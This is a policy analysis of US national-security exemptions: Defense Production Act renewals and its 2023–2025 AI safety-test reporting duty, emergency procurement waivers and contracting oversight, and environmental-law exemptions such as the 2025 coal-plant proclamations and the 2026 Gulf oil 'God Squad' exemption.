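Since 1950 Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, often for only a few months. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush relied on similar powers in other laws during the war, and Congress then backdated the renewal to cover the gap. The Act lapsed again in October and November 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress moved the Act's expiration date in December 2025 from 30 January to 30 September 2026.

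The next extension came in a stopgap funding law. The text prepared for that law in August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiration date to 11 December 2026. Both chambers passed the stopgap by large majorities, and Trump signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In early December, most of the Act's powers are therefore days from expiring. Congress has to pass another funding bill by the same date, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and could easily use that bill to extend the Act again.

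Sections 707 and 708 do not expire. If the Act lapsed, the president would lose the power to issue priority orders, but companies would keep their protection for obeying earlier ones, and munitions makers could still use the antitrust defence. There is a good reason to keep the protection for companies, which would hesitate to obey an order if that protection might vanish before a customer sued. But because neither section expires, Congress has no deadline for reviewing these exemptions, though it regularly reviews the government's powers to command industry.

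### The AI reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

The section 705 power to demand information does expire with the rest, and it was the basis of the first federal duty on AI companies to report safety tests. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Act to require reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At the time, few if any models exceeded the main threshold.

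Companies had to report to the government their training plans, their large computing clusters, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department was using the Act to compel these reports.

Biden's rule was modest because it set no minimum safety level for models and did not stop a company from releasing one that had done badly in testing. Rozenshtein notes that Republicans nevertheless called it overreach. Critics doubted that Congress had meant a power to survey defence industries to support continuing oversight of commercial software, and no court decided the question.

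In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required the reports every quarter, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. That day he revoked Biden's order along with dozens of others, and the reporting duty ended. He did not need a vote in Congress, a replacement rule or a finding that the reports had harmed security.

A finished regulation would have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to propose its repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. But the regulation would still have depended on a power that Congress must keep renewing. Biden had chosen the Act because it let him impose a duty without new legislation, which also made the duty easy to remove. Section 705 did not change in January 2025, so a later president could demand similar reports while it remains in force.

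### Proposals for a broader or a narrower Act

Supporters of a broad Act argue that nobody can predict the next emergency. A definition of national defense limited to the armed forces would have been of little use when hospitals ran short of masks. Senator Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for the Act. In the committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025), she calls the Act a tool to bring supply chains home and respond to emergencies.

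Critics answer that almost anything can now count as defence. Colin Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a way to subsidise favoured industries. The parties' attitudes to energy spending lend this some support. Some members of Congress objected when Biden spent Title III money on clean energy, and Republicans later set aside $1 billion with fossil fuels in mind. Pandemic supplies are the best argument for a broad definition of defence, but they do not justify using the Act for projects that Congress could fund through an ordinary energy bill.

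The main reform bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would narrow the Act in some places and widen it in others. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. In June its sponsor, Warren Davidson, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

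Under the bill, a president could issue priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit is weaker than it sounds because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force. The bill would also end the president's power to waive the conditions on Title III spending, limit most subsidies to a year at a time and keep government shareholdings below 15 percent. But it would add public health to the definition of national defence and drop the requirement for an act of Congress on large projects, leaving only a duty to notify Congress. Most of the powers would run until September 2031.

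One clause of the bill would let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations", a power the Act has lacked since it was passed in 1950. The president could use it to speed up purchases of critical technologies and minerals, or permits for the infrastructure needed to produce them. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define "relevant" or specify which permits the president could waive. Its summary of the bill also mentions no requirement that the president first find harm to national security. If officials treated AI as a critical technology, they could try to use the clause against safety conditions in federal purchasing rules or environmental permits for data centres.

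## What happens to procurement rules when the government is in a hurry?

American officials who buy for the government must normally let companies compete for the work, check that the price is fair and keep records for auditors. For many goods they must also favour American producers. Most of these duties are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main federal purchasing rulebook. Contracts can also include conditions that serve other policies, such as the child labour clause of 1918. Meeting these requirements takes time, and officials preparing for war have often decided they could not spare it.

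During the First World War, officials placed many orders informally, and suppliers delivered goods under agreements that did not meet the legal requirements for a contract. After the armistice, Congress had to sort out their claims in a bill covered by the U.S. House of Representatives' *Relief Where Formal Contracts Have Not Been Made* (1919). In December 1941, Congress gave permission in advance through the First War Powers Act, which let the president authorise agencies to make and change contracts without regard to other contract law if doing so would help the war effort.

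### Public Law 85-804

Congress passed a peacetime successor, Public Law 85-804, in 1958. Under the U.S. Code's *National Defense Contracts*, the president need only find that setting contract law aside "would facilitate the national defense". The law was supposed to apply only during a national emergency, but when the emergency that supported it ended in 1978, Congress exempted it from the general termination of emergency powers, according to the Brennan Center's *Presidential Power*. President Obama used the law in 2014 for contractors fighting Ebola in Africa, and President Trump extended it to the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2020.

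The peacetime law still has some limits. Officials cannot use it to avoid competitive bidding where another statute requires bidding, or to exceed legal limits on profit. They also cannot pay a contractor its costs plus a percentage of those costs, which would reward the contractor for spending more. Congress kept that last ban even in 1941.

Congress's control over large uses of the law has weakened. From 1973, officials had to notify Congress before committing more than $25 million, and either chamber could block the commitment within sixty days. Congress removed this veto in 1990 but kept the waiting period, and in 2022 it raised the threshold to $150 million. *Contractual Actions, Calendar Year 1994 to Facilitate National Defense* (1995), the Defense Department's report printed in the Congressional Record, lists 45 approvals and 5 refusals.

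The law's most important use today is probably indemnification, a promise that the government will cover a contractor's losses from an accident. The promise covers losses above what insurance pays, from risks that the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear in nature". A clause under this law puts the promise in writing, whereas the makers of Agent Orange had argued, unsuccessfully, that the government had implied one.

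Under this cover, the government pays the claims of injured third parties even if the contractor was negligent. If senior managers commit wilful misconduct, the government still pays those claims, but the company must bear the government's own claims and damage to its own property. The cover gives victims a defendant who can pay, but gives the company less financial reason to be careful.

The government can promise to cover a contractor's liability for risks that are "unusually hazardous", and the amount it might owe is unlimited. Contractors say that without this promise they could not accept work in which one accident might bankrupt them. According to *Defense Contracting* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, six parts of the Defense Department received only about 350 requests for the promise in fifteen years and generally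 approved them, though some offices could not produce figures for every year. No regulation defines "unusually hazardous". Contractors wanted a definition, while officials preferred to judge each case. Since the contract defines the risk, officials could in principle extend the promise to harm caused by an AI system.

### Competition and domestic content

Officials need a different exception to skip competition. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 lets them limit bidding when delay would seriously injure the government, or when publishing what it needs would compromise national security. They must usually justify the decision in writing, and in urgent cases must still approach as many companies as practicable. In 2008, after the experience of Iraq and Hurricane Katrina, Congress limited most urgent contracts to one year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.

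The government can cite national security both to impose domestic-content rules and to waive them. Congress restricts Chinese metals in American weapons to reduce dependence on a rival, but the Pentagon can waive the restriction if it finds that national security requires it. It did so in October 2022 to resume deliveries of F-35 fighters after discovering a Chinese alloy in one of their magnets. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 made the rules stricter by expanding domestic sourcing requirements and bans on suppliers tied to foreign adversaries, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

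### Other transaction agreements

An "other transaction" agreement is not subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Congress first let the Pentagon's advanced research agency use these agreements in 1989, for research projects, and later extended them to the whole department and to prototypes and production. Officials and companies negotiate from what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper", so they can leave out standard terms, such as those on cost accounting and intellectual property, which deter many commercial firms.

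The power is an exemption that officials can use without finding urgency or danger. A prototype project usually qualifies if at least one company or research institution outside the traditional defence industry plays a significant part. If officials awarded the project competitively and the prototype succeeds, they can order production without another competition.

Spending under these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Most of the growth came before 2021, when spending included $3.4 billion for COVID-19 vaccine work. The yearly amounts below are from GAO, in billions of dollars.

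| Fiscal year | Prototypes | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 |
| 2022 | 10.7 | 1.1 | 11.8 |
| 2023 | 14.0 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| 2024 | 16.1 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made other transaction agreements the default for programmes on the department's software track, and in April Trump ordered a preference for them across defence purchasing. Spending on them across all federal agencies nevertheless slipped slightly to $18.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the data company GovSpend. *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition* (Bennet, 2026) describes an August 2026 memo in which the Army renewed the push. The Pentagon already uses these agreements for AI, and in June 2025 it awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. Any safety terms in such an agreement depend heavily on what the two sides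 negotiate.

It is hard to tell how well the agreements work. From 2021 to 2024, about 94 percent of the money went to agreements in which non-traditional companies had a significant part, but the department does not know how much those companies received. It also told Congress that 48 prototypes had led to standard production contracts, but GAO could confirm only seven.

Officials often return to the ordinary rules. GAO examined 18 weapons programmes that had used these agreements for prototypes, and ten had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production. Officials wanted to see the contractor's costs and reduce the risk of overpaying. They seem to find the lighter rules most useful for experiments, before the government commits to buying in quantity. Eighteen programmes from two parts of the department are not enough to establish how common this is.

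### Negotiated contracts and renegotiated profits, 1941 to 1948

In March 1942 the War Production Board, which directed American war industry, told the armed services to negotiate contracts instead of taking sealed bids. Bidding would have been slow, and it works badly when nobody has built the product before and factories are already full. But a negotiated price can be far too high, especially when neither side knows what a new tank or engine will cost to make in large numbers.

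Congress responded in April 1942 by letting departments reopen prices and recover excessive profits, a process called renegotiation. Officials could see what a company had earned, which was easier than predicting it. The law had no precise formula for excessive profits, so companies complained that they could not tell how much they would be allowed to keep. The government's net gain was smaller than the sums it recovered, because a wartime tax would have taken most of the same profits.

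Congress revived renegotiation for the Korean War. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* (1958) lists several exemptions from it, including a partial one for durable productive equipment. Congress let the renegotiation power expire in 1976 and closed the board that ran it in 1979. Public Law 85-804 is still in force, so the exemption it grants has lasted much longer than the control on profits.

The Senate created the other wartime control, a committee to investigate defence spending, in March 1941, before the United States entered the war. Its leader was Harry Truman, then a little-known senator. He had toured military bases and found contractors earning a fixed profit however inefficient they were, according to *The Truman Committee*. Because the fee was fixed, contractors could not earn more by running up costs, but they also earned nothing extra for keeping costs down.

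The committee started with army camps, and the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program* describes what it found. At Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania, construction cost more than ten times the original estimate. The contract for Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri included 17 miles of railway to carry building supplies, but the builders could not finish the line in time and trucks brought everything. The Army changed how it awarded contracts after the committee reported.

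After Pearl Harbor, critics in the White House and Congress wanted to dissolve the committee. It survived and later criticised the War Production Board for employing "dollar-a-year men", executives who took a token government salary while their companies kept paying them. *Hegseth aims to cut through the bureaucracy with 'Deal Team Six'* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon again recruited businessmen in 2026, this time to change how it negotiates with defence companies. Whether they have a similar conflict of interest depends on the ties they keep to industry.

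The widely repeated claim that the committee saved $15 billion came from Truman himself, according to HistoryNet. The changes the committee forced, such as those to the Army's contracts, are a better measure of its work. Critics accused it of avoiding allegations by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People that military contractors discriminated in hiring.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

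In 2008, seven years into the war in Afghanistan, Congress created the bipartisan Commission on Wartime Contracting to study contracting there and in Iraq. Its *Final Report to Congress* (2011) estimated that waste and fraud had cost between $31 billion and $60 billion.

The commission estimated that roughly $31 billion to $60 billion of the $206 billion in contract and grant spending from fiscal year 2002 through 2011, part of it projected, was waste or fraud. It judged that 10 to 20 percent of the spending was waste and another 5 to 9 percent was fraud. It based these judgements on 25 hearings, 15 trips to the war zones, and hundreds of interviews, audits and inspections. The commission acknowledged that there was no accepted method for measuring waste. It called the estimate conservative, partly because it left out projects that Iraq and Afghanistan would later be unable to maintain.

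Much of the waste came from poor planning, unexpected security costs and projects that never suited the country, so the figure does not measure the cost of relaxing purchasing rules. Dov Zakheim, a commissioner and former Pentagon comptroller, gave PBS the example of workers who received a full day's pay when they worked 15 percent of the time, a problem that competition alone would not have fixed.

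The commission had better evidence for the cost of limited competition in the Army's main logistics contract. Kellogg Brown and Root won the contract in a competition in 2001. Over the next decade it grew to more than $36 billion, and the Army never opened the individual orders under it to other companies. When the Army brought in competing firms in Afghanistan, operating costs fell by 9 percent. The commission applied that rate to the whole contract and estimated $3.3 billion in avoidable cost. This assumes that competition would have saved the same percentage in Iraq, which is uncertain.

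In another case, officials buying fuel for Iraq wrongly decided that there had been adequate competition, although only one company could do the job. Because of that decision, the company did not have to provide certified cost data. The government had neither competition nor cost data to keep the price down, and it paid about $200 million more than a cost analysis could support.

Most of the ordinary rules still applied in these wars, but there were too few people to carry them out. The number of federal contract specialists rose by only 3 percent between 1992 and 2009, while contracting grew enormously. By 2010, more than 260,000 contractor employees were working for the government in the two countries.

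### The case for speed

Supporters of faster purchasing argue that delay can also cause deaths. Marines in Iraq urgently requested mine-resistant vehicles in February 2005, but the Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007. In November 2025 Hegseth argued that the department should accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in combat. *Durable Defense* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, blames a "risk-averse culture" that favours continuity over experiment.

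Congress accepted much of this argument in the defence act that Trump signed in December 2025. The act reorganised how major systems are bought around portfolios of related programmes, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). It also added penalties connected with bid protests, which are companies' legal challenges to contract awards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig attributes several of the act's themes largely to a bipartisan focus on China.

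The argument for relaxing procurement rules in urgent cases is hard to dismiss because bid protests, which help enforce those rules, can also delay wartime work. In 2009 the Pentagon tried to award Afghan police training under a contract meant for counter-narcotics work, which shut out the existing contractor, DynCorp. DynCorp protested, and GAO upheld the complaint. DynCorp then won the open competition, but more than a year after the Pentagon had planned to take over the programme.

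Lighter procedures can also save time without ending competition. The Space Force told GAO that an other transaction agreement cut two to three months from an expected five-month selection process, and four teams still competed. Dropping competition does not guarantee speed. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general criticised the Marine Corps for buying armoured vehicles from one company that repeatedly delivered late, although other suppliers were available.

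### Checking after the money is spent

In the Second World War, renegotiation and the Truman Committee replaced some of the protection that bidding had provided. Under renegotiation, departments had the legal power to take money back from contractors, and the committee could expose waste while officials still had time to change their contracts. Nobody has produced an estimate of waste for the Second World War comparable to the one for Iraq and Afghanistan, so we can't say which system lost a larger share.

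Auditors worked in Iraq from early in the war and challenged many of Kellogg Brown and Root's costs. But they depended on overstretched contracting staff to act on their findings. The commission could only make recommendations, and it closed in September 2011. Ten years later, the Pentagon had begun acting on 16 of the commission's 30 recommendations, according to Edwards (2021), in *GAO*.

Later checks work much less well for dangerous products than for high prices, because a department can recover an excessive profit years later but has to find a faulty engine before someone flies with it. The Truman Committee heard that an inspector who complained about rough bearings at Wright Aeronautical, an aircraft engine maker, was told they "couldn't be too choosey" in wartime. Officials took apart three engines that were ready to ship and found them unfit to install in an aircraft.

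The Pentagon's recent changes affect both kinds of control. In August 2026 it ordered software that would give it automated access to contractors' financial systems (Jamison 2026, *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*), which could make later checks on price much stronger. But the same month it asked companies how to streamline accounting and audit requirements (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms*).

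Checks on whether products work and are secure have weakened more clearly. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of outside checks on contractors' cyber security, leaving more companies to certify themselves. Compliance had cost some small firms nearly $600,000, according to the newsletter *Headlines*, and this helps explain the decision. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had only 15 of about 110 fast-track programmes on its oversight list in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

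## When has environmental law been waived for security?

Relaxing environmental rules can harm people who live near a base or factory and have no part in its work, whereas relaxing purchasing rules mostly costs taxpayers money. Congress nevertheless put security exemptions into most of the main federal environmental laws. Until 2025 officials used them rarely, and almost always for the government's own activities. Since then the Trump administration has used them for coal plants, chemical makers and oil companies.

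### The exemption powers

Most of the terms below come from GAO's *Military Training* (2008). The last two rows cover powers that private companies can benefit from directly.

| Statute | What it can exempt | Who decides | Finding required | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air, Clean Water, Noise Control and Solid Waste Disposal Acts | Federal facilities | President | "Paramount interest of the United States" | One year, renewable |
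| Coastal Zone Management Act | Federal activities | President | "Paramount interest of the United States" | No limit |
| Superfund law on hazardous cleanup | Defense and Energy Department sites | President | Necessary to protect national security | One year, renewable |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | Defense Department activities | Secretary of defense | Necessary for national defence | Two years, renewable |
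| Endangered Species Act | Any federal action, including permits for companies | A committee, which must agree if the secretary of defense makes the finding | Necessary for national security | No limit |
| Clean Air Act, toxic pollutants | Any fixed site, public or private | President | Technology to comply is not available, and exemption serves national security | Two years, renewable |
| Federal Power Act | Power plants under emergency orders | Secretary of energy | War or an emergency, such as a shortage of electricity | Ninety days if the order conflicts with environmental law, renewable |

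By 2008 the Defense Department had seldom asked for a case-by-case exemption. The best-known examples were the yearly Groom Lake exemptions and several for Navy sonar. No president had used the exemption for toxic pollutants, and no defense secretary had used the one for endangered species. GAO found that every request the department made had succeeded. The department may have asked only when its case was strong, but the officials who could have refused also worked for the president.

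### Six requests to Congress

In 2002 the Defense Department sent Congress a package called the Readiness and Range Preservation Initiative. Six of its provisions would have changed how six environmental laws applied to military training. Congress accepted three of them within two years but never accepted the other three, which the department kept requesting in its proposals through fiscal year 2008.

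| Law | Change the department wanted | Result | Did the law already have a security exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | Allow incidental harm to birds during training | Granted, 2002 | No |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | Let the defense secretary exempt activities, and narrow the meaning of "harassment" | Granted, 2003 | No |
| Endangered Species Act | Keep bases with an approved conservation plan free of "critical habitat" designations | Granted, 2003 | Yes |
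| Clean Air Act | Allow three years for training emissions to conform to state clean-air plans | Refused | Yes |
| Solid Waste Disposal Act | Stop treating munitions on active ranges as waste | Refused | Yes |
| Superfund law | Stop treating munitions on active ranges as a release of hazardous substances | Refused | Yes |

This is the closest these exemptions have come to a natural experiment. The same department made much the same argument about six laws at about the same time, so differences in its lobbying or in the foreign threat cannot easily explain the split.

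The changes granted were narrower than the word "exemption" suggests. For example, bases still had to consult wildlife officials about actions that might threaten a listed species, and the ban on harming such species still applied. The department objected to GAO's use of the word, which it thought made the military look as if it wanted to avoid its environmental duties.

### What GAO found about training

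In 2007 the House Armed Services Committee told GAO to study whether environmental law was harming military readiness. GAO staff visited 17 training sites, chosen partly because earlier work had found problems at some of them. They read readiness reports on active-duty combat units for fiscal years 2006 and 2007, including commanders' comments on why a unit was not fully trained. They also interviewed military officials, regulators and environmental groups.

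Environmental rules had changed some training. Marines at Camp Pendleton in California could use only about 6 percent of the base's 17 miles of sandy beach for major landing exercises, because of protected species and competing land uses. At a bombing range in Arizona, the Air Force cancelled 72 of 878 F-16 exercises in 2004 after finding endangered Sonoran pronghorn, a kind of antelope, in the target area. Elsewhere, trainers worked around the restrictions. Marines planted flags to represent foxholes instead of digging them, and some units pretended that closed areas were minefields or holy ground.

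The readiness reports, however, showed no overall harm. When Army, Navy and Marine Corps units fell short on training, their commanders gave reasons such as a lack of people or equipment, but did not cite environmental restrictions. GAO did not examine the Air Force's data, but the officials who managed it described the same pattern.

The reports are weaker evidence than they appear, because commanders did not have to record environmental restrictions. Many left them out when they had found another way to complete the exercise. A Marine who plants a flag instead of digging has completed the exercise on paper, even if he would have learned more by digging. Military officials argued that such substitutes made training less realistic but acknowledged that they could not measure the effect. The Defense Department agreed that the 17 sites had continuing problems, but some officials at those sites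 said they still had enough land to train their units.

GAO was more critical of the three requests that Congress refused. It expected the department to set out the benefits, costs, risks and alternatives, as for any large proposal, and found most of this missing. The department could not name a case in which the Clean Air Act had stopped it from moving troops or equipment into an area with poor air. Before the 2005 round of base closures, defence officials had asked the services whether the Act would be a problem for such moves, and the services had said it would not.

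The department also wanted protection from lawsuits that might force it to clean up a range while troops were still using it. But it could not name a private lawsuit under the waste law that had affected training on an active range. Under a 1997 EPA rule, munitions already did not count as waste when troops used them as intended on such a range. The Army itself imposed one firing restriction in Alaska after linking white phosphorus shells to waterfowl deaths.

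The department agreed that it should justify future requests more fully, but rejected the claim that it could feasibly have explained these three further.

GAO also looked for harm from the changes Congress had granted. It found none from the changes to the bird and endangered-species rules, but the effects of sonar on whales were still disputed. Between 2000 and 2007, the Navy and its partners increased the number of San Clemente loggerhead shrikes, an endangered bird, from about 18 to more than 88, partly through captive breeding. Environmental groups had no data showing that the changes had caused a decline, but they worried that regulators would have less control over the bases. GAO relied heavily on interviews and visited the sites only a few years after Congress acted, so it could have missed slower damage.

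### Why Congress refused three requests

Only the refused changes raised concerns about human health. According to the Congressional Research Service, their opponents warned about air pollution and exposure to hazardous substances. The dispute over the granted changes was about animals and plants.

State power is an equally good explanation. States write the plans for meeting federal air standards, and the military's proposal would have required the EPA to approve a plan even if military emissions kept an area from meeting the standards. State officials also feared losing their authority to check whether contamination was spreading from a military range. State attorneys general and air-pollution officials opposed the changes. States had less authority to lose under the three wildlife laws, which federal agencies mostly enforce.

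The strength of the evidence only partly explains which changes Congress granted. In March 2002 a federal court had ruled that Navy live-fire training on a Pacific island violated the bird law, and environmental groups had challenged Navy sonar under the marine mammal law. The department could not cite a comparable defeat under the pollution laws. But Congress also granted the critical-habitat change, even though the evidence for it was thin. The Fish and Wildlife Service already left most bases out of its designations, and its officials said that including them would have had little or no effect on training. GAO's criticism cannot explain the refusals either, because Congress had been turning the proposals down for years before the report appeared.

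Opponents also noted that the president could already exempt a base from any of the three pollution laws. The bird and marine mammal laws gave him no such power, so the military had a better case for changing them. The Endangered Species Act is again the exception. Party control does not explain much either, because Republicans held both chambers of Congress from 2003 to 2006 and still refused their own president's requests.

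Six laws are too few to separate these explanations, especially because health, state power and existing exemptions mostly predict the same outcomes. Health concerns and state opposition probably reinforced each other. People near a range had reason to fear polluted water, and state officials had the legal authority and political standing to act for them.

### Air pollution exemptions for private industry

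The 2002 requests concerned the military's own training, but the Clean Air Act's clause on toxic pollutants, such as mercury and benzene, lets the president exempt any private plant. Congress passed the first version of the clause in 1970, and no president used it for 55 years.

In March 2025 the EPA set up an email address and invited companies to request exemptions from nine recent rules by the end of the month. It asked them to explain why the technology needed to comply was not available and why an exemption would serve national security. Trade associations for chemical makers and refiners asked for an exemption covering all their members. People living near the plants had no formal chance to respond before the president decided.

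On 8 April 2025 Trump exempted 68 coal-fired power plants from emissions limits that the EPA had tightened the year before. These were nearly a third of the country's coal plants, according to *EPA Repeals Air Emissions Rule; Suit Challenging Exemption Proclamation In Limbo* (Mealey's, 2026). Later exemptions covered chemical plants, iron-ore processors, copper smelters, coke ovens and companies that sterilise medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. In all, the exemptions of 2025 and 2026 covered more than 180 facilities.

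Trump argued that the coal rule threatened a reliable source of electricity and depended on pollution controls that were not yet commercially viable. The EPA had concluded otherwise when it wrote the rule, estimating that about 93 percent of the coal capacity not due to retire had already shown soot emissions within the new limit. The remaining plants could face heavy costs, but the clause requires a finding that the technology is unavailable, not just expensive. Exempted plants still had to meet the older toxic emissions standards from 2012.

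Twelve environmental groups sued in June 2025. They argued that the president had to make findings about individual plants and could not exempt 68 of them together, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. In September Judge Paul Friedman paused the case because the EPA was reconsidering the underlying rule. The groups asked him to reverse this decision, warning that the government could use the same approach to "perpetually dodge review", but he refused in November.

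In February 2026 the EPA repealed the disputed parts of the rule, and the government told the court that the lawsuit was now moot. The court stayed the case in March without ruling on the exemption. Opponents could still challenge the repeal, and the EPA would then have to defend its own reasoning, but that challenge would not test Trump's security finding. The groups had also told Friedman that the exemptions were meant to stop companies from preparing to comply. Any company that delayed buying equipment in 2025 benefited from the exemption, even though no court had decided whether it was legal.

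### The Gulf oil and gas exemption

The largest exemption was in the Gulf of Mexico. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must ensure that projects it approves are unlikely to threaten the survival of a listed species. It consults a wildlife agency, which sets out its conclusions in a biological opinion. For Gulf drilling, this opinion also protects companies from liability for harming listed animals if they follow its conditions.

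A committee of senior officials, often called the "God Squad" because its decisions can allow a species to go extinct, can exempt a project from these duties. Congress created it in 1978, and it had made only three final decisions before 2026, according to *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026). In 1979 it refused an exemption for the Tellico Dam in Tennessee and granted one for the Greyrocks Dam on the Platte River. In 1992 it exempted 13 timber sales in Oregon, but the government withdrew them after environmental groups sued.

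An ordinary exemption requires an application, a public hearing, a report on alternatives and at least five of the committee's seven votes. The committee must also set measures to reduce the harm. Under the Act's national security clause, the committee has no discretion to refuse an exemption. No defense secretary had used this clause before 2026.

On 13 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the required finding for all oil and gas activities under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf. The six members of the Endangered Species Committee unanimously approved the exemption 18 days later, on 31 March. In its order, the committee concluded that the usual application requirements and standards did not apply (Endangered Species Committee, 2026).

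#### The government's case

Hegseth argued that lawsuits threatened oil production in the Gulf. In a finding issued under the Defense Department's new secondary title (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the Gulf produces about two million barrels of oil a day, 15 percent of American output. All of it relied on biological opinions that opponents were challenging in court. If a judge threw one out, federal agencies could not approve new work, and companies might have to choose between stopping work and risking prosecution.

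He said a halt would hurt military fuel supplies, because seven Gulf refineries supply 85 bases, and that Russia and Iran would earn more from their own oil. Government analysts estimated that losing the Gulf's production would raise the price of Brent crude by 19 to 24 percent in 2027. The country could replace less than a third of the lost oil from imports and its emergency reserve. Fighting with Iran was already disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

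The legal risk was real. In August 2024 a Maryland judge had thrown out the previous biological opinion because it underestimated the danger to wildlife, including from oil spills. She believed precedent required her to do so, but she delayed her ruling's effect. The wildlife agency issued a new opinion in May 2025, and opponents filed two lawsuits within hours. Hegseth argued that he could act without waiting for a judge to stop production.

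#### The critics' case

Production had not stopped, however. The Maryland judge extended her deadline until the agency could finish the new opinion, so there was no gap between the old opinion and the new one. Opponents argued in a complaint from the legal group Earthjustice that Hegseth had shown no irreconcilable conflict between drilling and the law. The president of Defenders of Wildlife said the Act "has not slowed an iota of oil" (AM 920 The Answer, *Trump officials exempt oil and gas drilling in the Gulf*).

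The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, objected more broadly that if the existence of a lawsuit is enough to justify an exemption, the same reasoning "could be applied to any litigation" (Bloomberg Law, *Group Asks Court to Reverse 'God Squad' Exemption for Gulf Oil*, 2026). This objection has some force because Hegseth treated delays and legal uncertainty as sufficient reasons on their own, without estimating how much oil would be lost as a result. His figures on prices and fuel supplies describe a complete loss of Gulf production. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* notes that his evidence of disruption to long-term planning was one trade-press article and one company's statement in a lawsuit.

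Federal scientists estimated in 2022 that only 51 Rice's whales remained. The 2025 opinion found that oil and gas activities could threaten the species' survival without precautions. Ship strikes are a major danger to the whales.

#### What still protects the whales

The committee said that protective measures included in the exempted activities "shall continue to be implemented", but it is unclear which measures this promise covers. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) describes them as the measures that the offshore regulators had required before consulting the wildlife agencies. If so, conditions that the wildlife agencies added later, such as steps to prevent ship strikes, might not continue. Harvard's programme reads the promise more broadly but doubts that anyone could enforce it under the Act, which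 no longer applies to the drilling.

Companies were still following the existing measures as of early May 2026, and the Marine Mammal Protection Act still protects the whales. But the exemption will last a long time, because it applies to existing leases and new ones issued through 2029, and the opinion behind it covers activity over a lease's projected 40-year life. The Congressional Research Service says officials might also use the same clause for drilling elsewhere, water projects or fishing.

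#### The lawsuits

The exemption quickly ended cases about the underlying science. In January 2026 a Louisiana judge, James Cain, had found parts of the 2025 opinion too protective of the whale and ordered the agency to redo it. He withdrew that order in April (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026). In June Judge Deborah Boardman in Maryland dismissed the environmental groups' complaint that the opinion was too weak, because the exemption had made the case moot. The groups planned to keep fighting the exemption itself in Washington (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*, 2026).

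Opponents of the exemption had three lawsuits in federal district court. Before the committee met, Judge Rudolph Contreras had refused to block the meeting, saying he doubted he had jurisdiction. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) then argued that only a federal appeals court could hear a challenge to an exemption. NRDC (2026), an environmental group that had brought one of the cases, replied that this rule did not apply because the committee had exceeded its authority. The Act allows only ninety days to file in an appeals court, so a group that filed only in the wrong court could lose its chance to have any judge examine Hegseth's finding.

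Hegseth's finding exempted the Gulf oil industry only from the Endangered Species Act, so opponents can still use other laws. On 17 November, environmental groups sued over an August sale of drilling leases, arguing that the government had skipped the review required by the National Environmental Policy Act (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review*, 2026). Three days later, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported that a court had ended another suit, which WORLD counted as the fourth against drilling in the Gulf.

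### Emergency orders for power plants

The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during a war or an emergency, without having to find a threat to national security. Congress amended the act in 2015 so that a plant is not in violation of environmental law if obeying the order forces it to break an environmental rule. If an order may conflict with such a rule, the secretary must limit the plant's hours to those the emergency requires and reduce the environmental harm as far as practicable. Before 2025, energy secretaries mostly used the power for storms, heatwaves and blackouts, usually because a utility or grid operator had asked.

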